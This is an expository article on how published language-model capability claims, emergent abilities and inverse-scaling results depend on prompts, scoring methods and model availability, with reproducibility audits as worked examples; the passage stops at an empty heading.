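# Re-running published capability claims for language models, and how results depend on the prompt

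## What is claimed when a paper says an ability has emerged?

A published capability claim states that a language model can do something, such as add large numbers or answer law exam questions, and gives a test score as evidence. Re-running the claim means giving the test again, either exactly as before or with different wording, to see whether the score holds up. Wording matters because a model's output depends on the exact text it receives, so two versions of the same question can produce different answers. This is especially important for *emergent abilities*, which researchers find in large models but not in small ones, because researchers usually compare many models using only one wording of the question.

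### Models, prompts and scores

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text (usually a word or part of one), given everything before it. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). GPT-3, the OpenAI model where much of this literature starts, came in eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, so the larger models also took more compute. This isn't always true across model families. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and its Gopher has 280 billion, but they took about the same compute because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on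 about four times as much text.

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, so it continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, so that it responds sensibly to a bare request. The early emergence claims mostly concern base models.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with known answers, and a prompt is all the text that a model receives for one item, including any instructions, solved examples and layout. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared prompts with different numbers of solved examples. A zero-shot prompt describes the task but has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. The examples do not change the model's parameters. In chain-of-thought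 prompting, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as a few-shot method, the solved examples include intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before its answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can have a similar effect without any examples.

A tester then has to decide how to read an answer off the model, which is the scoring method. One option is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each permitted answer and take the highest. Brown and colleagues did this for multiple-choice tasks, usually averaging over tokens so that long answers did not lose out for being long. On three datasets they used a different formula, because it gave better results on practice data:

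$$\text{score(answer)} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and examples})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{“Answer:”})}$$

Dividing in this way lowers the scores of answers that are likely regardless of the question. The other option is to let the model generate text and then look for the answer in it.

The metric, a separate choice, is the rule that turns answers into a score, such as accuracy (the share of items right) or exact string match (credit only for output identical to the answer key). Two testers can report different accuracies on the same items because their scoring methods differ. If a model answers a yes/no question with "they differ", a strict text parser marks it wrong, while a comparison of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" might well mark it right.

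### The definition

"Emergence" has a loose sense and a narrow one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that in the loose sense everything a neural network can do is emergent, since developers design only its structure and training procedure. In the narrow sense, emergent abilities are those that appear suddenly as models grow. The standard definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which describes an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". A 2025 survey, also titled *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, still uses their account as its reference point.

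In practice the definition describes the shape of a scaling curve, a plot of test score against model size or training compute. The score stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. A forecast based on the small models would have been that larger ones would also score near chance, which is the main reason the finding drew attention. Wei adds in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that nobody specifies these abilities in training, where the only goal is to predict the next word.

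Wei and colleagues did not set a numerical threshold for "near chance". Two of them sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced collection of benchmarks, by reading the curves and agreeing on labels by hand, reasoning that any numerical rule would also involve a subjective choice. That seems fair, but it means the number of emergent abilities depends partly on their judgement. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks from BIG-Bench alone.

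The definition covers both tasks and methods. Most of Wei's 137 entries are tasks that large models can do from a few-shot prompt and small models cannot. The other 12 are methods, mostly ways of prompting, that help only large models. A method counts as emergent if, below some scale, models score no better with it than without it, or score worse. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in LaMDA models from Google trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more. Instruction tuning is also on the list, but its reported threshold soon fell. One team found that it hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at around 100 billion, and shortly afterwards another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

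### Two examples with numbers

One BIG-Bench task mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). LaMDA models do the same at about 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). The compute threshold on this task therefore differs about fivefold between the two model families, and Wei and colleagues say that it is not a fixed property of the ability.

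Brown and colleagues had run their own arithmetic tests two years earlier, and their results put the jump at a different scale. Their 175-billion-parameter model got 80.2% of three-digit additions and, oddly, 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got less than 10% of either, a difference they describe as a jump. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, also describe the GPT-3 addition curve as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. Yet the survey by Wei and colleagues, citing Brown and colleagues, lists three-digit arithmetic as emerging at 13 billion.

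The best possible blind guess at the sum of two random numbers below 1,000 is right about one time in a thousand, so even a score of 5% is far above chance. But few people would say a model can add if it gets 19 sums out of 20 wrong. Whether the ability is "present" at 13 billion parameters depends on whether the reader takes that to mean scoring above chance or being able to add, and the definition of emergence doesn't specify which.

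The other standard example is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of 57 multiple-choice tests in subjects such as history, law and mathematics, on which guessing scores 25%. Averaged over all subjects, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion parameters, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, do much better. But when Wei considers each subject separately, seven of them, including anatomy and high-school psychology, already count as emergent in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The threshold for the Chinchilla family is therefore 7 billion or 70 billion parameters, depending on which subjects are included in the score.

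Wei and colleagues took most of their curves from other people's papers. The MMLU plot draws on three papers, as does the plot for Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The number of solved examples in the prompt also varies. The BIG-Bench plots use two and the Word in Context plot uses one, while GPT-3's published score on the Word in Context test set comes from prompts with 32. These differences are less of a problem for a jump within one model family, where the testers normally give every size the same prompt, than for comparisons between families, where a gap between two companies' models may partly reflect differences in their prompts.

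### The parts of a capability claim

"GPT-3 can do three-digit addition" is shorthand. The result behind it involves a model, a set of items, a prompt, a scoring method and a metric. Written out in full it goes something like this:

The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model, was asked to add 2,000 pairs of whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. Each prompt gave solved examples and then a question in the same format, "Q: What is 556 plus 497?" followed by "A:" on a new line. The model answered in free text, and 80.2% of its answers exactly matched the correct sum.

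Changing any one part of the claim makes it a different claim, often with a very different score. The score drops below 10% with the 13-billion-parameter model, and to 9–10% with five-digit numbers even for the largest model. It falls somewhat with fewer solved examples. A metric that credited each correct digit would produce a different curve, and Wei and colleagues themselves warn that exact match may make gradual improvement look like a jump.

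Some of the evidence supports the shorter version. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions, so memorised answers can explain very little of the score. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests a flawed calculation rather than a lookup. The largest model with no examples also beat every smaller model with many, so the gap between sizes does not depend on the number of examples. But the test used only one phrasing, so it gives no direct evidence of how the models would have done with "556 + 497 =" or with the same sum in a story about apples.

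### The Word in Context case

Each item in the Word in Context benchmark (WiC) has two sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "admit" has different meanings in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". Guessing scores 50%.

GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set. Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings of the task, and none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two passages, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, and suggested its architecture as a possible explanation. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes while processing the first sentence can take the second into account. They suggested that a model of similar size that used context in both directions might do better.

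GPT-3 did get one discordant score, about 55% with a few-shot prompt on the development set, which is a separate batch of items for trying things out before the final test. Wei and colleagues mention this score in a footnote and set it aside because it did not seem to result from scale and did not carry over to the test set. They do not give a cause, but picking the best of several prompts on the development set could produce this sort of gap between development and test scores.

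PaLM, a later Google model, also processes text from left to right. With a one-shot prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla performed at chance even at their largest sizes, but PaLM rose above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute. Wei and colleagues treat this as a caution about negative results, because GPT-3's developers had attributed the failure to the model's architecture and more scale turned out to be enough.

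Scale was enough, but two later tests suggest it was not necessary. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) used an open model of only 6 billion parameters, which scored 53.3% on WiC with an ordinary prompt containing three solved examples. Having the model turn each item into more natural questions and answer those raised the score to 59.0%, and combining the answers from several such prompts raised it to 61.0%. Wei and colleagues' own list of emergent abilities includes this prompting method as one that works from 6 billion parameters, while listing WiC as emerging at 540 billion.

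The other test used GPT-3 itself. In *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, a post on the engineering blog of the writing tool HyperWrite, Brockman (2023) gave the original model ten solved examples. Each example stated what the word meant in each of the two sentences before giving the answer. The model then did the same for each new item. Brockman tried this in three layouts.

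| Model | Prompt | WiC score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 32 examples, test set | 49.4% | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 32 examples, development set | 55.3% | Arora and colleagues, from published GPT-3 results |
| Open model, 6 billion | 3 examples | 53.3% | Arora and colleagues |
| Open model, 6 billion | Reworded as questions | 59.0% | Arora and colleagues |
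| Open model, 6 billion | Reworded, several prompts combined | 61.0% | Arora and colleagues |
| Original GPT-3 (Davinci) | 10 examples with meanings, plain text, development set | 60% | Brockman |
| Original GPT-3 (Davinci) | The same as JSON, a data format | 57% | Brockman |
| Original GPT-3 (Davinci) | The same as program code | 55% | Brockman |

Brockman's title claims more than these scores support. All three come from the development set, where GPT-3 had already scored 55%, a gain that did not carry over to the test set. The code layout scores no higher than that. Even 60% is well short of the 69.6% that BERT-Large, a much smaller and older model, reached on the test set after training on the task. The comparison between the 6-billion-parameter model and GPT-3 is also weak, because the scoring method changed along with the prompt. Arora and colleagues read answers from generated text,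 while the GPT-3 figure comes from comparing the probabilities of the options.

Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the architecture makes WiC impossible, or that the task needs anything like 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues' results do support the narrower claim that, among the models they compared, only the largest PaLM beat chance with a one-shot prompt.

### Exact re-runs and prompt variation

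The WiC example involves two kinds of check. An exact re-run repeats a published test with the same items, prompts and scoring, on the same model or a new one. Prompt variation means deliberately changing the prompt while keeping everything else the same.

An exact re-run on the same model can show whether the published number is right. A discrepancy points to a mistake, a lucky draw of examples or some setting that the original paper left out. An exact re-run on a new model can show whether a threshold belongs to the task or only to the models that existed at the time. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, with only 62 billion parameters, scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion were near chance. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. An exact re-run cannot show whether a result depends on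 the prompt's wording, because the wording stays the same.

What a new prompt shows depends on whether the original claim was that a model can or cannot do a task. If the claim is that a model *cannot* do it, a single prompt under which the model reliably succeeds is enough to refute the claim. Brockman was looking for such a prompt, and a score of 60% on the test set would have made a much stronger case. If the claim is that a model *can* do the task, failure under a new prompt doesn't invalidate the original score, but it narrows what the score supports from a general ability to an ability under certain wordings. Results are harder to interpret when the new prompt gives extra help. Solved examples that spell out word meanings may draw out an ability the model already had, or they may make the task easier, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which happened.

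Psychologists distinguish direct replication, which repeats an experiment's procedure as closely as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis with a different procedure. When a conceptual replication fails, the effect may not exist or the new procedure may not measure it properly. Similarly, when a model fails on a reworded prompt, it may lack the ability or the new prompt may not measure that ability properly.

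## Why should the first re-run use the original prompts?

If a tester runs an old test on a new model and also rewrites the prompt, a change in the score could come from the model, the prompt or both. Using the original prompts first avoids this problem. The clearest example is a 2022 dispute about the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Researchers have since run most of the comparisons that were missing when the dispute began, so we can check how much the prompts mattered.

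### The contest and its first four winners

Inverse scaling means scores fall as models grow. The organisers suspected it might be fairly common, because developers train models to predict human text, and getting better at this could make a model worse at what its users want. For example, a larger model has memorised more famous quotations, so it may be worse at copying a misquotation exactly.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' own account of the contest. The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers gave no second prize ($20,000) or grand prize ($100,000), largely because no entry made a strong enough case that failing the task would matter in the real world. Entrants had to supply at least 300 test items and a scaling curve for GPT-3 models. As part of the contest, the organisers then re-ran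 exactly the same items on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with a task that only exploited quirks of GPT-3.

*Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the first-round winners, describes four tasks. Each item has two possible answers, and scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to them, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | Example item | Right answer | Tempting answer |
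|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | 0 | A beagle is not a type of: dog or pigeon? | pigeon | dog |
| Quote Repetition | 2 | Copy a line from Shakespeare that now ends "plays many pango" | pango | part |
| Redefine Math | 0 | π now means 462. What is its first digit? | 4 | 3 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 10 | David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He played and won $5. Was that the right decision? | no | yes |

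On Negation QA, small models score near chance, while larger ones score below it because they answer as if the "not" weren't there. On Quote Repetition and Redefine Math, small models do well, while larger ones more often give the familiar quotation or use the symbol's usual meaning.

Hindsight Neglect works differently, because the trap is in the solved examples. David's bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake even though he won. But in all ten examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. A model can therefore follow the rule "winning means the decision was right", which fits every example but gives the wrong answer for David. Several readers of the announcement complained that this makes the task ambiguous. The organisers replied that the people they hired to check the answers had agreed with the answer key on every item sampled.

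### A re-run that changed the prompts

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the four tasks. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model in the contest, and was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any of the contest's models. The first version of the paper reported U-shaped scaling on three of the tasks, meaning that scores fell with model size and then rose again. On this account, most of the declines found in the contest were temporary, and extending them to larger models would have produced bad forecasts.

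Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that some of these were no longer the tasks on which the contest had found inverse scaling. The Google team had added a solved example to some prompts that originally had none, which Perez thought was probably a huge hint. On another task, the team had used fewer examples than the original, although misleading examples had caused the inverse scaling. Perez concluded that some comparisons with earlier models were invalid, and that the results were not strong evidence that more scale reverses the trends.

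The contest had claimed that scores fall with model size on its own prompts. The first version didn't test whether this continued at PaLM's scale, because it used modified prompts. If every PaLM model got the same modified prompt, the U-shape within the PaLM family is still a real finding about that prompt.

### Old and new models, old and new prompts

There are four combinations of model and prompt, and the first version compared two that differ in both respects.

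| | Original prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Contest models (GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and others) | The contest's published results | Missing from the first version's comparison |
| PaLM | Missing from the first version | The first version's results |

Write $S(\text{model}, \text{prompt})$ for a score. The difference between the two filled corners is then a sum of two parts:

$$S(\text{new}, \text{new}) - S(\text{old}, \text{old}) = \big[S(\text{new}, \text{old}) - S(\text{old}, \text{old})\big] + \big[S(\text{new}, \text{new}) - S(\text{new}, \text{old})\big]$$

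The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of then changing the prompt. Both contain $S(\text{new}, \text{old})$, the new model's score on the original prompt. Without that score, we cannot divide the total between the two effects.

*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the paper, gives figures for all four cells within the PaLM family. On Negation QA, the 62-billion-parameter model serves as the old model, and the new prompt adds one solved example.

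| | Original prompt | One example added |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 40.0% | 52.7% |

A tester who changed the model and the prompt together would see the score rise 23.7 points, from 29.0% to 52.7%, and might well credit the whole rise to scale. But switching to the larger model on the original prompt adds 11.0 points, and adding an example to the prompt contributes the other 12.7. If the tester changes the prompt first, the example adds 5.7 points and the larger model adds 18.0, because the example helps the larger model more. A full account therefore needs results for both models on both prompts.

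The first re-run should use the new model on the original prompt because this is the only missing combination of model and prompt that tests the published claim directly. It also usually takes the least work. The Google team only had to run PaLM, because they could take the other models' scores from the contest's results. To use changed prompts fairly, they would have needed new runs on Gopher, Chinchilla and Anthropic's unreleased models, which few outsiders could have arranged. Even an exact re-run is harder than it sounds if the original paper leaves out details.

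### The second version, and a mistake in it

For the second version, Wei and colleagues switched to the contest's exact prompts and scoring, and now reported U-shaped scaling on two of the four tasks. Perez said he was happy with the new setup, and found the result somewhat surprising given how consistently the contest's models had got worse.

The second version kept the modified prompts as a separate condition and added chain-of-thought prompts. The scores below are percentages. Two were wrong in the second version, and their corrected figures are in brackets.

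| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | Original, no examples | 43 | 46 | 45 (29) | 40 |
| | Modified, 3 examples | 54 | 54 | 23 | 60 |
| | Chain-of-thought | – | 49 | 68 | 85 |
| Redefine Math | Original, no examples | 82 | 79 | 69 | 48 |
| | Modified, 1 example | 45 | 51 | 52 | 45 |
| | Chain-of-thought | – | 85 | 94 | 94 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Original, 10 examples | 47 | 20 | 29 (45) | 88 |
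| | Modified, 3 examples | 50 | 22 | 33 | 100 |
| | Chain-of-thought | – | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| Quote Repetition | Original, 2 examples | 97 | 86 | 81 | 100 |
| | Chain-of-thought | – | 97 | 92 | 100 |

Wei had accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter scores for Negation QA and Hindsight Neglect, and noticed only when reproducing both tasks for the third version. In this exact re-run, the same team used the same model and prompts, and caught a mistake that changed a headline result. With the scores corrected, Negation QA falls to 29% and recovers to 40%, so Wei and colleagues counted it as U-shaped too, bringing the tally back to three out of four.

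Part of the mistake remained for a while. A later version still says that the modified format alone changes scaling on Negation QA from slightly inverse to U-shaped, which fits only the swapped numbers. Those numbers were also weak evidence for inverse scaling. The task has 300 items, so each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and scores of 43, 46, 45 and 40 are hard to distinguish from a flat line.

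Judging by the scores, I think Perez's objection made a difference, even though the final tally matched the first version's. Negation QA is the best example.

With the modified prompt, the largest model scores 60%, which suggests that scale has given it some ability to handle negation. With the original prompt it scores 40%, which is worse than guessing and no better than the smallest model. The prompt makes a bigger difference on Redefine Math, where scores fall from 82% to 48% as model size increases with the original prompt but stay close to chance at every size with the modified one. The inverse trend disappears because the small models get worse, while the largest barely changes. The objection mattered least for Hindsight Neglect, where the U-shape appears with both ten examples and three.

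### Chain-of-thought also changed the scoring

A model can't write out its reasoning if the tester only compares the probabilities of two answers. For the chain-of-thought prompts, Wei and colleagues therefore let the model generate text and looked for an exact match after the words "the answer is". They also listed the answer options and put at least one solved example in every prompt. Comparing these scores directly with the original ones would mix up the effect of reasoning with the effects of the other changes.

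The modified prompts without chain-of-thought solve most of this problem, because they have the same format as the chain-of-thought prompts and leave out only the reasoning. On Negation QA, the largest model scores 40% with the original prompt, 60% with the modified one and 85% with reasoning. Comparing only the first and last scores would attribute 45 points to reasoning, when 25 is the better estimate. On Redefine Math, the corresponding scores are 48%, 45% and 94%, so reasoning accounts for the whole gain. The exception is a subtask that asks for remainders such as 876 mod 23, where even the largest model stays near chance with chain-of-thought.

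Moving from the original to the modified prompts still changes several things at once. On Redefine Math, the smallest model's score drops from 82% to 45%, and these scores alone don't show whether the example, the listed options or the new scoring caused the drop. In the published paper, which used an expanded version of the task, adding an example lowered the smallest model's score only from 71.5% to 64.8%, so the answer format probably contributed more to the drop than the example did.

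### All eleven tasks

The published paper covers the winners of both rounds. With the original prompts, PaLM shows U-shaped scaling on six of the eleven tasks, steady improvement on one and inverse scaling on four. McKenzie and colleagues accept that scores start to improve on seven tasks, but point out that on three of the six U-shaped ones (Negation QA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, the updated Quote Repetition) larger PaLM models still do worse than small ones. Their objection seems right, because a curve is called "U-shaped" if scores rise at the end, and a reader could easily take the term to mean that the largest model has made up the earlier loss.

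Wei and colleagues then added one solved example to each prompt, taken from a set the organisers had released. The four inverse curves became U-shaped or flat. An earlier version of the paper had reported that Redefine stayed inverse even with an example, with the largest model scoring 52.2%, but an error in the organisers' first data release had caused this result. With the corrected data, the score is 69.1%. Using the original materials therefore doesn't protect against faults in them, but it makes those faults easier to trace.

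One of the four tasks, Pattern Matching Suppression, shows how much results can depend on the choice of prompt. The model has to continue a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A with an *unexpected* symbol, so the right answer is A.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| One example, drawn at random for each item | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| One fixed example | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
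| The same fixed example with reasoning | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |
| No example, "Let's think step by step" | – | 20.7 | 20.9 | 13.2 |

The label "inverse scaling task" fits the first and third rows, though the decline in both is from nearly zero to zero. It doesn't fit the second row, even though the second and third both use one-shot prompts that differ only in the example shown. The fourth row peaks at 8 billion parameters. A scaling trend holds for a particular task, prompt, scoring method and range of models, so a claim that names only the task is incomplete. Wei and colleagues draw much the same conclusion in the 2022 version, and add that the chain-of-thought results do not invalidate the ordinary ones.

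Chain-of-thought doesn't always help. On Sig Figs, which asks for numbers rounded to a given number of significant figures, the largest model scores 72.8% with the same fixed example but 43.1% with chain-of-thought. Adding "Let's think step by step" without an example clearly helps on only two of the ten tasks tested, and on Resisting Correction it lowers the largest model's score from 82.7% to 19.2%. Where scores fell, the models had often produced blank lines instead of reasoning, which then disrupted the final answer. Some of those low scores may reflect the procedure for getting an answer more than what the model can do.

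High scores can also be misleading. In Modus Tollens, the model must say whether a conclusion follows from two statements, and the right answer to every item is "yes". PaLM's scores with the original prompt are 100%, 0%, 57.7% and 76%. The smallest model's perfect score probably comes from a habit of answering "yes", as McKenzie and colleagues suggest for the sharp swings between 100% and 0% on this task. An exact re-run repeats flaws like this one.

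### New prompts on the contest's models

The organisers, McKenzie and colleagues, filled the remaining cell, old models with new prompts. They gave models from Anthropic and DeepMind up to 72 solved examples, or as many as would fit. The trend improved on most tasks, including Pattern Matching Suppression and Modus Tollens. On others, the examples raised scores at every model size, but scores still fell as the models grew, as with Redefine on Gopher and Hindsight Neglect on Anthropic's models.

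The examples lowered scores on Sig Figs for all the models tested in the contest, and on Negation QA for the larger Anthropic models. But a single example raised the largest PaLM model's score from 59.9% to 74.2% on Sig Figs and from 40.0% to 52.7% on Negation QA. The comparison isn't clean, because the numbers of examples differ, but it suggests that a tester can't measure a prompt's effect on one model and subtract it from another model's score. Perez's guess that an example would be a huge hint holds for PaLM on these tasks, but apparently not for the models in the contest.

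### Later models and longer reasoning

GPT-4 arrived after the contest had ended, and OpenAI shared some results with the organisers. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. GPT-4 also did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown (choosing which new fact would help to answer a question) and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, which asks for a famous phrase with a different ending, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as GPT-3, because they knew little about how OpenAI had trained it. The Hindsight Neglect result shows that a newer model can do the task with the original prompt, but not that size is the reason.

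The creators of Negation QA went on to study why its curve changes shape. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found inverse, U-shaped and positive scaling on the task, in that order, as they moved to stronger prompting methods or model families. They split the task into answering the plain question, which improves steadily with scale, and understanding the negation, which improves suddenly. A simple model shows how the two could combine. Suppose a model knows the answer to the plain question with probability $a$ and takes account of the "not" with probability $n$, independently. With two options, it is right if it succeeds at both parts or fails at both:

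$$\text{accuracy} = an + (1-a)(1-n) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2n-1)$$

Knowing more answers lowers the score when $n$ is below one half and raises it when $n$ is above. For example, a model with $a = 0.9$ and $n = 0.1$ scores 18%, while one that knows nothing scores 50%. A prompt that draws attention to the negation raises $n$, so the curve turns upwards at a smaller model size. The low point therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, as we would expect from the PaLM results.

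More recently, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested whether models get worse when they reason for longer. On the contest's tasks, models trained to reason at length declined very little as their reasoning got longer. This doesn't contradict the contest's claim, which was about larger models. To find a decline, the researchers had to build new tasks. In one, the model must count the fruits in a description of two items, such as an apple and an orange, that also contains irrelevant mathematics or program code. Claude Opus 4 gets almost every question right with little or no reasoning, and about 85–90% with long reasoning when the distraction is mathematical.

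The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the prompt. Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length either by asking for a certain amount or by letting the model decide and sorting its answers by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer when it chose its own length, but showed no such fall when the prompt set a budget. In another task, predicting grades from data with misleading features, longer reasoning led some models to rely on the wrong features, and adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

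## What stops an exact re-run, and what must be published to allow one?

Wei and colleagues could exactly repeat the Inverse Scaling Prize tests because the organisers had released the items and prompts, and because Google owned the new model. Most people who want to check a published result have neither advantage. Often the paper leaves out the prompt, or the company has withdrawn the model or changed it without renaming it.

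### An audit of software-engineering papers

Software-engineering researchers use commercial language models for jobs such as translating code from one programming language to another. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examines how many papers on such work can be repeated. The team collected 78 papers with language-model experiments from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering. They added eight from a second 2024 conference, taking only papers with a badge for sharing their research material.

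| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 86 |
| Used OpenAI models | 65 |
| Also supplied code and data that looked usable | 18 |
| The team could run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500, and sometimes repeated only part of the original experiments. They counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the range containing 95% of their own results.

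This test is strict, so "none fully reproduced" sounds worse than it is. In one of the two partly reproduced papers, 25 of the 32 figures fell inside the range, and most of the misses were tiny (0.857 against 0.862, for instance). Even if nothing had changed since publication, about one figure in twenty should fall outside a 95% range, so a paper with 32 independent figures would pass on all of them only about 19% of the time.

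Other gaps were too large to explain this way. A paper on code translation reported that 79.9% of its translations from Python worked, while the re-runs gave 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper named its model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick a version. The original figure may be wrong, or it may be right for a different version of GPT-4. The team deliberately didn't ask the original researchers for help, which might have settled the question.

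Most of the obstacles had little to do with language models. Of the 86 papers, 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little to use. Among the 18 that looked usable, the team found missing scripts, unspecified library versions and bugs. Sixteen papers had a badge certifying that their material was reusable, but a year later half of them didn't meet the badge's requirements.

### Missing prompts and unavailable models

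Only 50 of the 86 papers reported their prompts or prompt templates, and only 29 gave the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Eight named the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

AI companies leave similar gaps. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complain that many papers introducing new models don't give enough of the prompt for anyone to recreate it. The GPT-4 and PaLM 2 papers also reported scores for internal versions that outsiders could not use. Mai and Liang re-ran MMLU on 25 models using HELM, Stanford's open evaluation program, and compared the results with the companies' figures. Each prompt included five solved examples.

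The re-run scores differ from the published ones by up to 5 percentage points. All eight models available only through a company's servers scored lower on the re-run, by 3.1 points on average. GPT-4, for example, fell from 86.4% to 82.4%. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored higher on the re-run, and only one of the 17 (Mistral 7B) moved by more than 2 points.

This could mean that companies chose prompts that suited their own models, or that outsiders find it harder to set up a hosted model properly. Mai and Liang ran into the second problem with Claude. Anthropic's servers rejected prompts for Claude 2 that weren't laid out as a dialogue, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they added an instruction to give a single letter. So they could not use the same prompts for the Claude models as for the others, let alone Anthropic's original prompts.

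Even a perfect description of a test doesn't allow a re-run once the company has withdrawn the model. In the software-engineering audit, Angermeir and colleagues could check only the GPT-3.5 part of one paper, because most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was no longer available. Downloadable weights reduce this risk, because anyone who has kept a copy can still run the model.

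### Hosted models that change

That paper introduced a method for improving code summaries by adding automatically extracted facts about the code to the prompt. It did not report which version of GPT-3.5 it used. On the version the auditors chose, the method still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the ordinary prompt on Python and PHP, so a reader who adopted it relying on the paper might have made their results worse.

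ChatGPT4PCG, a competition to design game levels, provides a more controlled case. Entrants write a prompt that gets ChatGPT to build capital letters out of falling blocks in a physics game. The organisers send each prompt ten times for each of the 26 letters, then score the structures on stability and resemblance to the letter. About six months after the 2023 contest, Moradi Karkaj, Nelson and colleagues sent the 15 qualifying prompts again and ran the organisers' scripts (*Prompt Wrangling*). They also tried 100 responses per letter, which gave the same ranking as ten.

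| Entry | Contest score | Re-run score (10 responses per letter) |
|---|---|---|
| The Organizer | 47.84 | 33.58 |
| dereventsolve | 31.15 | 20.75 |
| Soda | 4.76 | 3.42 |
| AdrienTeam | 3.35 | 3.14 |
| hachi | 1.57 | 13.11 |
| Prompt_Wranglers | 0.00 | 14.34 |

The top two entries' scores fell by about a third, mostly because of how the contest calculates scores. Each score is a share of the total for all entries, so when hachi and Prompt_Wranglers improved, the other entries' shares had to fall. Without those two, the winner's share of the remaining points goes from 49% to 46% and the runner-up's from 32% to 29%, so the results for the other 13 entries largely held.

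Prompt_Wranglers was the researchers' own entry, and its score of zero was part of the reason for the re-run. The organisers' script reads only the text between triple backticks, which mark code in a chat reply. ChatGPT left these out during the contest, so the entry scored zero regardless of how well the blocks were arranged. Six months later, ChatGPT included them. The researchers couldn't explain why hachi improved. They suggest that others keep every input and output, because having ChatGPT's replies from the original contest would have made the comparison much easier.

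### Had GPT-4 got worse?

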